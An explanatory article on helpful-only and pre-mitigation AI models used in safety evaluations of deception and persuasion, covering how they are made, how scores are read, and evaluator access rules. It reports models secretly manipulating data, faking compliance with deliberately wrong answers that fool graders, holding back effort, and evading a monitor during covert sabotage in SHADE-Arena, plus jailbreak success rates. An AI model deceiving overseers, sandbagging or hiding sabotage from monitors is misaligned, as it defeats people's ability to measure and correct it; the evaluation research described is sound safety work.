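# Helpful-only models in tests of deception and persuasion

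## What helpful-only models are and why deception is tested on them

A helpful-only model is a version of an AI language model that its developer has trained or altered to comply with requests that the production model, the version released to users with safety training, would refuse. Developers such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, build helpful-only models mainly for safety testing, and the public does not normally use them. Developers test how well a system could write a scam, run a propaganda campaign or help with a weapon if it did not refuse. Deception and persuasion are among the abilities they test this way. Deception covers both lies that a user requests, such as a fraudulent email, and lies that a model tells its own user or developer during a task.

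### How an assistant learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to act as an assistant. They commonly say the further training aims to make the model helpful, honest and harmless. A standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A separate preference model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant then trains on many prompts with the preference model's score as its reward.

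Because the feedback comes in batches, a developer can leave one of the goals out. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked Anthropic's model for help with questions, documents and plans, and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into harmful responses, such as a plan for a bank robbery, and marked the more harmful of two so that training could discourage it. A model trained on both sets learns to politely decline to plan the robbery. Training on the helpfulness set alone doesn't reward declining, and the researchers found that the resulting models were "far easier to red-team", meaning easier to provoke into harmful output.

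The two goals conflict measurably. Preference models that the researchers trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at judging the other. Honesty is harder to separate from helpfulness because the helpfulness raters also rewarded honest answers. A helpful-only model of this kind has therefore had some training in honesty and none in lying. It will write a lie on request, but that alone does not make it more likely to lie unasked.

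### From "helpful-only" to "pre-mitigation" and back

Later in 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues used the phrase "helpful-only AI assistant" in *Constitutional AI* for the model they started from in a new kind of harmlessness training. They had the assistant answer harmful prompts, criticise each answer against a written principle and rewrite it, then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. At this stage researchers were using the helpful-only assistant for training and not yet to measure danger.

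OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's procedure for tracking catastrophic risks, described this use as testing "pre-mitigation" models. OpenAI committed to running the same tests on a pre-mitigation and a "post-mitigation" version of each model. The pre-mitigation tests were to cover the "worst known case", including copies fine-tuned for a particular misuse with no mitigations in place. Persuasion, one of four risk categories, included deception and social engineering.

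A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) defines pre-mitigation models as research versions that lack the additional safety training of the launched ones. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, rates the pre-mitigation model as Medium risk for persuasion. By the time of the o3 and o4-mini models that spring, OpenAI had moved to a second version of its framework, which had three tracked categories and no longer included persuasion. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) returns to the older name and describes custom post-training to create a "helpful-only" model. "Pre-mitigation" and "helpful-only" overlap but are not exact synonyms, since a mitigation in the 2023 framework could also be a restriction on who gets access.

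### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A model's capability is what it can do when it tries, while its propensity is how often it does something in a given setting when it has the choice. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour, gave o1 a data-processing job in which the goal in its instructions clashed with what the user wanted. OpenAI reported that o1 secretly manipulated the data in 19% of runs when it was instructed to pursue the goal strongly, and in 6% when it was merely given the goal. The change in wording affected o1's propensity to falsify the data, but not its ability to do so.

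Safety training mainly changes a model's propensity to give harmful help, by teaching it to refuse or limit that help. It does not reliably erase the underlying skill. System-level safeguards are the classifiers, monitors and account controls around the model, and they leave the model itself unchanged. OpenAI trained o1 to refuse political persuasion tasks, added moderation classifiers to warn or block, and suspended users it caught misusing the model.

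In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, without the relevant safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity task, an older model handles it instead, so Fable 5 performs about as well as that older model on cyber tests. Switching off a classifier doesn't make a model helpful-only, because the model may still refuse by itself.

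### The score as a product

A working formula holds these pieces together:

score = compliance rate × success rate when the model tries

The compliance rate is the share of test attempts in which the model tries to do what the test asks. If the model tries in 400 of 1,000 attempts and succeeds in half of those, it has 200 successes and a score of 20%, which is 0.4 × 0.5. This formula counts a refusal as a failure, which is reasonable for persuasion because a model that declines to write the message persuades nobody.

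The numbers in the following table are invented.

| Model | Compliance rate | Success when it tries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, production version | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| B, production version | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| A, helpful-only version | 98% | 80% | 78% |

On the production scores, B looks more than three times as dangerous as A. B is much worse at deception and scores higher only because it rarely refuses. Testing the helpful-only version of A corrects the ranking, provided that removing the refusals left A's skill at deception intact, which testers have to check.

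Testing the production model and leaving out its refusals can give a misleading success rate. The sample may be small, since a model that complies with 10% of 1,000 requests makes only 100 attempts. A worse problem is that the tasks it attempts may differ from those it refuses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the tasks in a test are mild (hide a surprise party from a friend) and half are serious (talk a pensioner out of her savings). The model attempts every mild task and succeeds at 90% of them. It refuses every serious task, but would have succeeded at 40% of them. Leaving out the refusals gives a success rate of 90%, while the true rate across the whole test is 65%. With a different mix of tasks, the measured rate could be too low instead. To measure success on the serious tasks, a tester needs a model that attempts them.

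In one OpenAI test, people chose which of two short political messages they found more persuasive. OpenAI left the released o1 out of the results because it refused to write the messages, so the test did not measure how well that version could write them. The pre-mitigation o1 did take part and won 47.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, roughly an even match.

Some test designers avoid the problem by choosing tasks that no policy forbids. OpenAI ran one such task, a game called MakeMeSay, on the same models. In it, one model tries to get another to say a secret codeword without arousing suspicion. OpenAI noted that telling a model to play a game breaks no rule, so models should almost always comply and the win rate should mostly reflect skill. The game is less realistic, though, because getting a model to say "crate" only loosely resembles fraud.

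Newer safety training also makes it harder to count how often a model complies. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give "safe-completions", in which the model helps as much as the safety policy allows instead of refusing outright. OpenAI says this suits requests that are safe to answer in general terms but dangerous to answer in detail. Testers therefore get answers that are neither refusals nor full attempts.

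### Why developers want the success rate by itself

A production model's hidden skill matters even if the model refuses to use it, because its compliance can change quickly, often through the actions of someone other than the developer.

Users can jailbreak a model by writing prompts that get round its refusals. When OpenAI let the public attack o1 on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan, 6% of submitted attempts to elicit harmful text succeeded, as did 5% of those using images and 5% of those seeking malicious code. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each submission had an independent 6% chance of success, which is a simplification, an attacker would have about a 71% chance of at least one success in twenty tries. Once a model has been jailbroken, the content of its answer depends on its skill. OpenAI attributed o1's slightly higher jailbreak rates for violence and self-harm,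 compared with GPT-4o, to the longer and more detailed answers o1 gave once its refusals had been bypassed.

Weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can also be stolen. A thief would have the model without its classifiers and account controls, and could fine-tune it until it stopped refusing. OpenAI's 2023 framework therefore required hardened security for a model at High risk before mitigations, so that nobody could circumvent the mitigations by taking the weights. The framework allowed release only if the risk after mitigations was Medium or lower. A developer with only the post-mitigation score would not have known how well to guard the weights.

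Measuring how well the current model can deceive also gives a developer some warning of what a badly behaved successor could do. A successor may be just as skilled at deception but more inclined to use it, because its training went differently or because a flaw went unnoticed.

Helpful-only models are not sold to the public, so their scores exaggerate the risk from ordinary use. But a low helpful-only score is more reassuring than a model's refusals, because a lack of skill would protect people even if every refusal failed. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 remained well below the capability needed to run an influence operation on its own, and that the fully trained model continued to refuse.

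That reassurance is limited too, because testers can never be sure they have finished elicitation, which means bringing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. OpenAI therefore calls its results a lower bound on capability. A capability score also does not show that a model will not deceive on its own initiative. For the highest risk level, OpenAI's 2023 framework asked for separate, dependable evidence that the model would not start tasks at that level unless explicitly told to.

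### Answers that only look compliant

So far the formula has treated every answer that is not a refusal as a genuine attempt. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) showed in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* that this assumption is unreliable, because some models answer harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but is deliberately wrong. In one example, the open-weight model QwQ-32B gives instructions for synthesising "Neuroxin-9" and "Cyanide-12", neither of which exists.

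The researchers first measured how inclined models were to deceive. They gave more than 80 models harmful requests and asked them to choose between refusing (giving up helpfulness), complying (giving up harmlessness), and pretending to comply with a flawed answer (giving up honesty). The prompt contained examples of all three, and the model reasoned in a scratchpad before choosing. Many models preferred to pretend, but GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 almost never did. Because the prompt listed the fake answer as an option, the rates may overstate how often models would think of it themselves.

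They then measured how well the models could fake answers by instructing them to do so. They discarded the refusals and passed the remaining answers to eight automated judges that researchers use to decide whether a jailbreak has worked. The fakes fooled all the judges to some degree, including StrongReject and HarmScore, whose designers had tried to distinguish accurate answers from merely compliant ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fakes fooled all eight judges.

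Skill at faking rose reliably with a model's general capability, but the preference for faking was only weakly correlated with it, and that correlation was not statistically significant (r = 0.21, p = 0.18, across 41 models). Grok 3 was honest, while Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 were not, and the researchers found no clear cause. A developer can therefore make a fair guess at its next model's skill at deception, but its preference for deception is much harder to predict.

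Fake answers distort test results in different ways depending on the grader. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 60, answers 10 sincerely and fakes 30 answers. A judge that cannot spot fakes reports 40 successful jailbreaks when there were 10. A grader that checks the facts underestimates the model's capability instead. If 8 of the 10 sincere answers are correct, it finds 8 correct answers in 40 apparent tries and reports a success rate of 20%, when the rate among real tries was 80%. Faking can look the same in the scores as sandbagging, which is deliberately performing below one's ability on an evaluation, but Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues distinguish the two because the fakes are aimed at a malicious user and not at the evaluator.

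A helpful-only model should have less reason to fake, since its developer has removed the goal that conflicts with helping, but this is an inference because the study tested released models. A developer still has to check whether the model has any habit of giving bad answers after its refusals are removed. Anthropic ran such a check for Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card, as quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company took 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, some of them from a helpful-only snapshot (a copy saved during training), and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade them for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness.

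A grader of this kind could fall for a good fake, as the eight judges did, unless it also sees the model's reasoning. When Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues let GPT-5 read both the reasoning and the answer, it caught deliberate errors about as well as their other detector, a simple classifier trained on the tested model's internal activations. On three open-weight models, the classifier flagged over 99% of faked answers and under 5% of ordinary ones. But it did poorly on smaller models and failed when the written reasoning did not match what the model was doing. It also needs access to the model's internals, which outside testers of a closed model can get only from the developer.

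## How developers produce a model that does not refuse

A production model refuses harmful requests because of several layers of protection, which a developer can remove separately. OpenAI trained the reasoning version of GPT-5 to refuse every request for help with biological weapons, and to give only general answers about biology that could be used for good or harm. Outside the model, a fast classifier flags conversations about biology, and a second model decides whether the user may see each answer. OpenAI also reviews accounts and bans people who try to use the model to make a biological threat.

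Of these layers, only the refusal training is in the weights, and making a helpful-only model requires removing the effects of that training. Developers and outsiders do this in different ways, which leave the model with different habits, and honesty is the habit that matters most in a test of deception.

### Keeping a copy from before safety training

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, and a developer can save a copy at any of them. A copy saved before safety training rarely refuses because nobody has yet taught it to. It keeps everything the model had learned by that point, including any honesty its early trainers rewarded.

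The snapshot also lacks whatever the developer taught the model later, which may include a good deal of skill, so the method works well only if safety training comes last. Bai and colleagues trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together, and no snapshot from such a run has all of the skill without the refusals. A developer who trains this way can train a second branch of the model without the harmlessness part. The branch never learns to refuse, but because it is trained separately from the production model, it may differ in other small ways.

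Anthropic tests many snapshots of each model. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists several with broad safety training, several helpful-only ones and the final candidates for release. Some snapshots did better on weapons-related tests and others on hacking or autonomous work, so Anthropic included all their scores in the report on which it based its safety decision. It did the same for Claude Opus 4.6 nine months later. This is a cautious way to measure skill, but the best biology score and the best hacking score may come from different snapshots.

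### Training a model towards compliance

A developer can instead continue training a late copy of the model, this time rewarding answers that carry out the request. The late copy keeps skills that an early snapshot would lack. The extra training is meant to change only whether the model refuses, but refusal is not stored separately in the weights, so other behaviour can change too. Testers therefore have to check the model's skill and conduct afterwards.

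The "custom post-training" that OpenAI names for GPT-5 could mean any training after a model has learned to predict text, so it is unclear which copy of the model the company started from. Results from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested GPT-5, offer weak evidence that OpenAI further trained a nearly finished model rather than an early snapshot. SecureBio's table dates the production version July 13 and the helpful-only version July 26, although the later date may only record when OpenAI prepared the copy for testers.

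SecureBio needed the helpful-only version of GPT-5 for its longer biology tests because the production version refused every prompt in them. In these tests, a model has to design something or work through a task with tools.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for testing a version of the model with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals" on its capability tests. It notes that this may require a separate variant but does not specify how to produce one. The rule applies to the framework's tracked categories of biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Deception appears only in a list of areas for further research, as one way a model might undermine its safeguards. A variant could therefore meet the standard on every biology test and still refuse to deceive someone.

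A low refusal rate may also hide remaining effects of GPT-5's safe-completion training. If the extra training stops the refusals but not the vague answers, the variant will appear to comply while still leaving out details.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a helpful-only variant of Mythos 5 with its "behavioral harmlessness safeguards trained away". Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, grade 2,440 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, including 1,700 from the helpful-only variant, for signs of refusal, deliberate error or weak effort. Researchers then read the nine transcripts that scored above a low threshold.

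In six of the nine cases, the helpful-only variant considered refusing and then decided to make a proper attempt. In two more, the task was to design DNA fragments that would evade DNA suppliers' screening, and the variant's reasoning included an intention not to optimise too hard for evasion. Anthropic had not intended this behaviour, but judged that it probably had little effect on its results because the reasoning did not seem to lead to refusals or materially worse work.

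Eight cases in 1,700 is under half a percent, but the count relies on the model writing down its reluctance. A grader would have more trouble spotting a variant that held back without mentioning it. The transcripts suggest that the extra training changed the model's behavior but left intact much of its knowledge about which requests are harmful. Anthropic describes a variant that would acknowledge that an AI agent shouldn't cooperate with misuse and then cooperate anyway.

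### When outsiders hold the weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy. As with stolen weights, the only safeguard that comes with the copy is its safety training, which outsiders can weaken by training the model further or editing its weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) lets researchers measure the resulting "safety gap," the difference in effective dangerous capability between a production-ready model and the same model without its safeguards.

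Before releasing a model's weights, developers have to plan for attackers who fine-tune it. OpenAI wants its tests to match the access an attacker would have, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what testers should do if the company plans to release the weights. A test that used only prompts would underestimate what someone could do by retraining the model.

Outside researchers who alter an open model know exactly what they did to it and can publish as much of that as is safe. They usually know much less about its original training. If the altered model lies easily, they may not be able to tell whether their changes made it less honest or whether the original model was already prone to lying.

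### The same weights with fewer safeguards

A developer can also switch off the safeguards around a model without changing its weights. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the clearest example, because Anthropic states that they have the same underlying weights. Fable 5 has extra classifiers that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work on building frontier AI models, and attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Mythos 5 runs without the relevant classifiers.

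Mythos 5 is still not a helpful-only model, because Anthropic trained it to behave according to Claude's constitution, its written account of the values it wants the model to have. That training shaped the weights of both versions. The helpful-only variant of Mythos 5 is a third version with different weights, which Anthropic used for some of its biology tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes another release in two forms with different levels of safeguards.

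Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5 misbehaved, including by deceiving people, and expects Fable 5 to behave similarly because the two share weights. That is reasonable for lies a model tells on its own initiative, since none of Fable 5's new classifiers is designed to detect those. Results from the helpful-only variant don't carry over as easily, because that variant has different weights.

OpenAI tested GPT-5's safety training without the classifiers, using difficult prompts from biology PhDs who were trying to extract forbidden information. The model gave an acceptable answer 92% of the time, so the classifiers were needed for the other 8%. A tester who switched off only the classifiers would still have had a model that held back on most of these prompts.

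Some tests of deception can be run without training the model to stop refusing. In SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage, a model receives an ordinary job and a harmful side task, and has to complete both without making a second, monitoring model suspicious. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 attempted the side task in nearly every run, so Anthropic did not have to train away its refusals, and the scores mostly reflect how well it hides what it is doing. Mythos 5 succeeded without detection in 14.4% of runs when the monitor could not see its reasoning, and almost never when the monitor could.

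### What the developers disclose

Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 describe its helpful-only models as snapshots "where safeguards and other harmlessness training were removed", as the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 puts it. "Snapshot" suggests a copy saved during training, while "removed" suggests that the model once had the harmlessness training. The wording could describe an early copy, a separate branch or later retraining. For Mythos 5, Anthropic's phrase "trained away" more strongly suggests retraining.

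Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the least detail. It mentions a helpful-only version that exists during training and "does not include any safeguards". This version probably lacks at least some of the safety training, because on another page Anthropic contrasts it with a "fully trained" model that refused to run influence campaigns. The phrase about safeguards is not enough to establish this, because Anthropic also describes Mythos 5 as being without safeguards, and there it means the classifiers.

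OpenAI's phrase for GPT-5 describes little more than the general type of method. Neither company says which version of the model it started from, how much extra training it did, or how often the finished variant refuses on deception tests specifically.

Developers have a good reason to withhold some details of how they make these models, because full instructions would help anyone who wanted to strip the refusals from a stolen or published model. But they could say in a sentence or two which kinds of training a variant kept and which it lost, without explaining how to reproduce it.

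### Whether honesty training goes too

The most important omission for deception tests concerns honesty. A developer can train a model to refuse scam requests without training it to tell its user the truth, and vice versa.

OpenAI describes GPT-5's honesty training separately from its refusal training. To reduce deception, it gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting what it could not do. Some were coding tasks that needed a network the model could not reach. In others, OpenAI disabled the web browser or left out an image the user asked about. When OpenAI later removed the images from a set of questions about charts, its older model o3 gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. On coding tasks with a hidden obstacle, the rates were 47% for o3 and 17% for GPT-5. The two models differ in many ways, so the honesty training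 may not account for the whole drop.

OpenAI does not state whether the helpful-only GPT-5 kept the honesty training. That training may have survived if the company retrained the finished model to comply, but the variant may never have had it if the company started from an earlier copy.

The wording for Opus 4.6 also leaves unclear whether the helpful-only snapshots had honesty training. Anthropic aimed to make the production model helpful, honest and harmless. It defines the helpful-only snapshots as lacking the harmlessness training, which taken literally means they kept the honesty training, but the name "helpful-only" suggests they had neither. The constitution that guides Anthropic's newer models covers both honesty and avoiding harm, so it may be harder to remove one and leave the other.

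For tests of technical knowledge this hardly matters. A tester asking about chemistry wants a correct answer, and honesty training, if anything, makes a model more likely to give its best one. Often the tester doesn't need a helpful-only model. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), researchers without access to one put multiple-choice chemistry questions to the released models and found that refusals were "vanishingly small". The questions were mild enough for the models to answer, but still tested knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70–75% right. When the questions were open-ended, o1 complied with 10–15% of the requests and GPT-4o with half. The researchers could measure knowledge and compliance separately because both versions of the questions drew on the same facts.

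Deception is harder to split up this way. Picking the most convincing lie from a list of four shows that a model can recognise a good lie, but not that it can keep one up through a long conversation. To test whether it can keep up a lie, a tester needs the model to lie, and honesty training teaches it not to.

The error that leftover honesty causes depends on what the test measures. In a test of capability, it can make a model look less skilled than it is. Anthropic found that the helpful-only Mythos 5 readily pointed out the limitations of its work in its final reports. This was useful in the biology tests because it would make a half-hearted attempt easy to notice. In a test where the model has to pass off false results as real, the same habit would reveal the deception, and the low score would reflect this habit more than the model's skill.

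In a test of propensity, missing honesty training makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a production model deceives its user in 5% of runs and the helpful-only version does so in 25%. If removing the refusal training alone would have raised the rate to 8%, the loss of honesty training accounts for most of the rise. If it would have raised the rate to 22%, the loss of honesty training matters little. A tester with only these two versions can't tell which case is true. Testing a third version, with the refusals removed and the honesty training kept, would settle it.

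A user who jailbreaks a production model gets round its refusals, but does not necessarily undo its training to report honestly on its work. If honesty training accounts for most of the gap, the 25% figure is weak evidence of how a jailbroken model would behave, and better evidence of how a future model would behave if its honesty training had failed.

The uncertainty is greatest for lies that a model tells its own user or developer, because honesty training targets those. It matters less for lies a user requests, such as a fake news story, where refusal training is usually the main obstacle. Anthropic's audit of the helpful-only Mythos 5 found few significant changes in its behavior, which suggests that removing harmlessness training can leave most other behavior unchanged. But the audit covered one model produced by one company's method, and other methods could have different effects.

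| Route | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot from before safety training | Nothing in the copy itself, which simply lacks all later training | Skills and habits from earlier training, including any early training in honesty |
| Further training towards compliance | The weights: refusals fall, and other habits may shift | Most knowledge and late-learned skills. Honesty training may survive if the starting copy had it |
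| Outsiders alter an open-weight model | The weights, in whatever way the outsider chooses. The developer's classifiers and account controls are also absent | Most knowledge, and an uncertain share of the original training in honesty |
| System-level safeguards switched off | Nothing in the weights. Classifiers no longer block or redirect requests | All of the training, including refusals and honesty |

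## Who is given access and on what terms

The developer of a helpful-only model decides who may use it. If only its own staff test the model, outsiders have to trust the results, even though the developer has said little about how it made the model. If outside groups also test it, the developer has to give them access to a model that will answer almost anything.

### Who tested GPT-5, and with what

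OpenAI named nine outside organisations that tested GPT-5 for its release in August 2025. For two of them, SecureBio and Apollo Research, it reported results on the helpful-only version.

SecureBio used both the production and helpful-only versions through OpenAI's API. It also had a helpful-only version of the older o3, so it could compare the two generations without refusals interfering. Its staff questioned the models by hand on hazardous topics and matched their findings to the steps in OpenAI's unpublished analysis of how a biological attack might unfold, so OpenAI presumably shared at least part of that analysis.

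Apollo ran 26 evaluations, with more than 4,600 samples in over 180 test environments, to see whether GPT-5 would take covert or deceptive actions. It had rate-limited access to the production version's internal reasoning, which can help show whether a false statement was a lie or a mistake. OpenAI published a separate deception rate for the helpful-only version but does not state whether Apollo could read that version's reasoning.

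OpenAI does not mention a helpful-only version in its account of the work of METR, a research nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes. METR had three weeks, saw reasoning traces in some of its assessments, and received all the key background information it asked for. Much of this information consisted of OpenAI's assurances that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that the company knew of no internal tools that would drastically improve performance. METR said the information gave it much more confidence than in earlier pre-release evaluations. It also expected testers of more dangerous models to need more rigorous methods, perhaps including further training to bring out the models' abilities.

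Pattern Labs, a security company, gave the model 50 turns at each of its hacking challenges and used techniques meant to draw out its best performance. OpenAI does not mention a helpful-only version here either, and does not give the time allowed.

The system card is a summary, so METR or Pattern Labs may have had a helpful-only version that it doesn't mention. The omission matters more for Pattern Labs. METR's main measurement came from software tasks, which a production model has little reason to refuse, but Pattern Labs tested hacking, and Microsoft's red team found that GPT-5 typically refused explicit requests for working attack code. In the Pattern Labs tests, GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It was therefore willing to attempt many of them, but a reader cannot tell whether refusals contributed to any of the failures.

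Some testers needed the safeguards left on because they were testing them. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, spent 80 hours over one week trying to get past GPT-5's protections. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received prototype versions of the safeguards, along with the design of OpenAI's monitoring system, its policy on biological content and the reasoning of the monitor models. The institute found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusals without making it less capable, although OpenAI's monitor then flagged the output. One jailbreak got past every layer of protection, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the system card. A jailbroken model that keeps its skills is close to what a helpful-only model is supposed to imitate, so these results support testing helpful-only models.

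| Group | What it tested | Helpful-only version mentioned? | Other access mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biology | Yes | Helpful-only o3 for comparison |
| Apollo Research | Covert and deceptive actions | Yes | Rate-limited access to the production version's reasoning |
| METR | Autonomy, sandbagging and sabotage | No | Three weeks, background information, some reasoning traces |
| Pattern Labs | Hacking | No | None |
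| UK AISI | Cyber, biology and chemistry, safeguards | No | Early access, prototype safeguards, unpublished design and policy documents |

### What the EU asks of companies

Such arrangements usually rely on one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

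The European Union has tried to set common terms in its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI means general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the Code commit to its measures as a way of meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

The Code requires a company to give its evaluation teams "adequate access" to the model. Where appropriate, this includes the model's reasoning, its internal workings and the version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". The teams should also receive information such as the model's specification, relevant training data and past test results. Under the Code, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods, and the teams should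 have enough engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that might artificially lower a score.

The words "if it exists" mean that the Code does not directly oblige a company to build a helpful-only model. A company without one would still have to meet a separate rule on elicitation, which requires its tests to get at least as much out of the model as a relevant attacker could. The Code names fine-tuning as one way to do this. If attackers could plausibly train the refusals away, a company that tested only the refusing version would struggle to show that it had met the rule.

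It is also unclear whether the access rule covers external evaluators. The Code's list of what a company must report to the EU's AI Office ties the rule to "internal model evaluation teams" and has a separate entry for external evaluators. But external evaluators must test under the same appendix that contains the rule, which suggests that they should get comparable access. The Code generally requires external evaluation as well as internal testing, except when a model is about as safe as one already assessed or when a company fails to appoint qualified evaluators.

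The Code is more explicit about monitoring after release. A company must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning, and the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations, including a helpful-only version if one exists. The company may exempt a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one. It must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, but may set stricter criteria and security measures for the less protected version.

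The Code also protects these evaluators. A company may not train its models on their test data without permission, or retaliate against them if they follow certain rules, such as not using their access in ways that seriously endanger the public. It may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because disclosure would materially increase the risk.

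The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks. One of them, "harmful manipulation", covers persuasion, deception and personalised targeting of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Deception also appears under another, loss of control. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, tracks neither persuasion nor deception. The Code defines the least protected version "with regard to the systemic risk" under test, so a variant that still refused to manipulate anyone would probably be the wrong one for a manipulation test.

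In their reports to the AI Office, companies must describe the access they gave internal and external testers, so the regulator should be able to see what a public system card leaves out.

### How much access is "appropriate"

The Code's term "appropriate" is broad, and a company can satisfy it through best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to make the term concrete. They separated access to the model, information about the model, and time, and combined these into three access levels that they believe match the Code's three standards.

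Access levels depend largely on how much of the model's internals a tester can see. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the model's answers, and sometimes its reasoning. With grey-box access, the tester can also see some of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each word, and can fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access gives a full view of the internals and full control over further training.

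| Level | Access to the model | Information (examples) | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Black-box: helpful-only versions, snapshots, reasoning, classifiers on or off | System prompt, topics of safety training, the company's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2, "the state of the art" | Grey-box: adds unfiltered fine-tuning, output probabilities, classifier responses | Adds detailed descriptions of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days | Models with significant jumps in capability |
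| AL3, "more innovative" | White-box: adds full access to internals and custom training | Adds breakdowns of training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Models whose release depends on the results |

Helpful-only models are in the lowest access level, AL1, because a tester can use one by sending it prompts, without seeing its internals. AL1 separately lists the ability to switch off classifiers.

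Charnock and colleagues argue that the Code probably requires at least AL1. They reason that companies have to provide the least protected version for monitoring after release, and that providing it before release is likely to cost about as much and carry similar security risks. A company could object that a leak before release is worse because it would also expose an unreleased product. The Code's pre-release rules already mention helpful-only versions, so the argument is needed only to decide when providing one is "appropriate".

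AL1 gives testers 20 business days, which is a demanding version of best practice. Charnock and colleagues note that external evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and again with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, or 15 working days if it worked continuously. Charnock and colleagues are inconsistent about whether 20 business days is enough. They describe AL1 testers as having too little time to design their own tests, but elsewhere treat the same period as long enough for thorough work. They acknowledge that they relied on public information, which may not reflect what companies actually provide, and that the Code is open to interpretation.

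For deception tests, the higher access levels could solve problems that a helpful-only model leaves open. A tester with AL1 access receives a variant that the developer made, and may not know whether it kept the effects of its honesty training. AL2 would let the tester fine-tune the production model to remove its refusals, know what the extra training had contained, and compare the result with the developer's variant. AL3 would let testers look inside the model for signs of lying or sandbagging, as some researchers already do with open-weight models. Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

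A company cannot fully make up for a shortage of one kind of access with another. Output probabilities can help a tester who is short of time, because they can give a more precise estimate from fewer samples. But a tester with only a few days will struggle to use extensive background documents, and no amount of documentation will reliably reveal a hidden behaviour that shows up only in the model's internals.

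### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors examine a developer's whole company and check its safety claims with "deep, secure access to non-public information", which could include model internals, training processes, records of how the company makes decisions, and interviews with staff. The audits would cover information security, deliberate misuse and unintended model behaviour, and so would include both lies a user asks for and lies a model tells without being asked.

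The paper ranks audits by four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify, whereas the access levels describe what a tester receives. At the lower assurance levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the first level the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline. They want the leading companies to reach the second soon and think the top two are not yet feasible.

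A tester who is given a helpful-only model usually cannot verify its origins and must rely on the developer's assurance that it came from the model planned for release and that the extra training did not damage the skills being tested. METR similarly accepted OpenAI's assurance that nobody had suppressed GPT-5's capabilities. An auditor with access to the training records could check such assurances.

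### The case for wider access

The main argument for giving testers access to helpful-only models is that they can miss dangerous abilities without them. SecureBio, for example, would have missed such abilities if it had run its longer biology tests only on a model that refused them all. Charnock and colleagues call this kind of miss a false negative.

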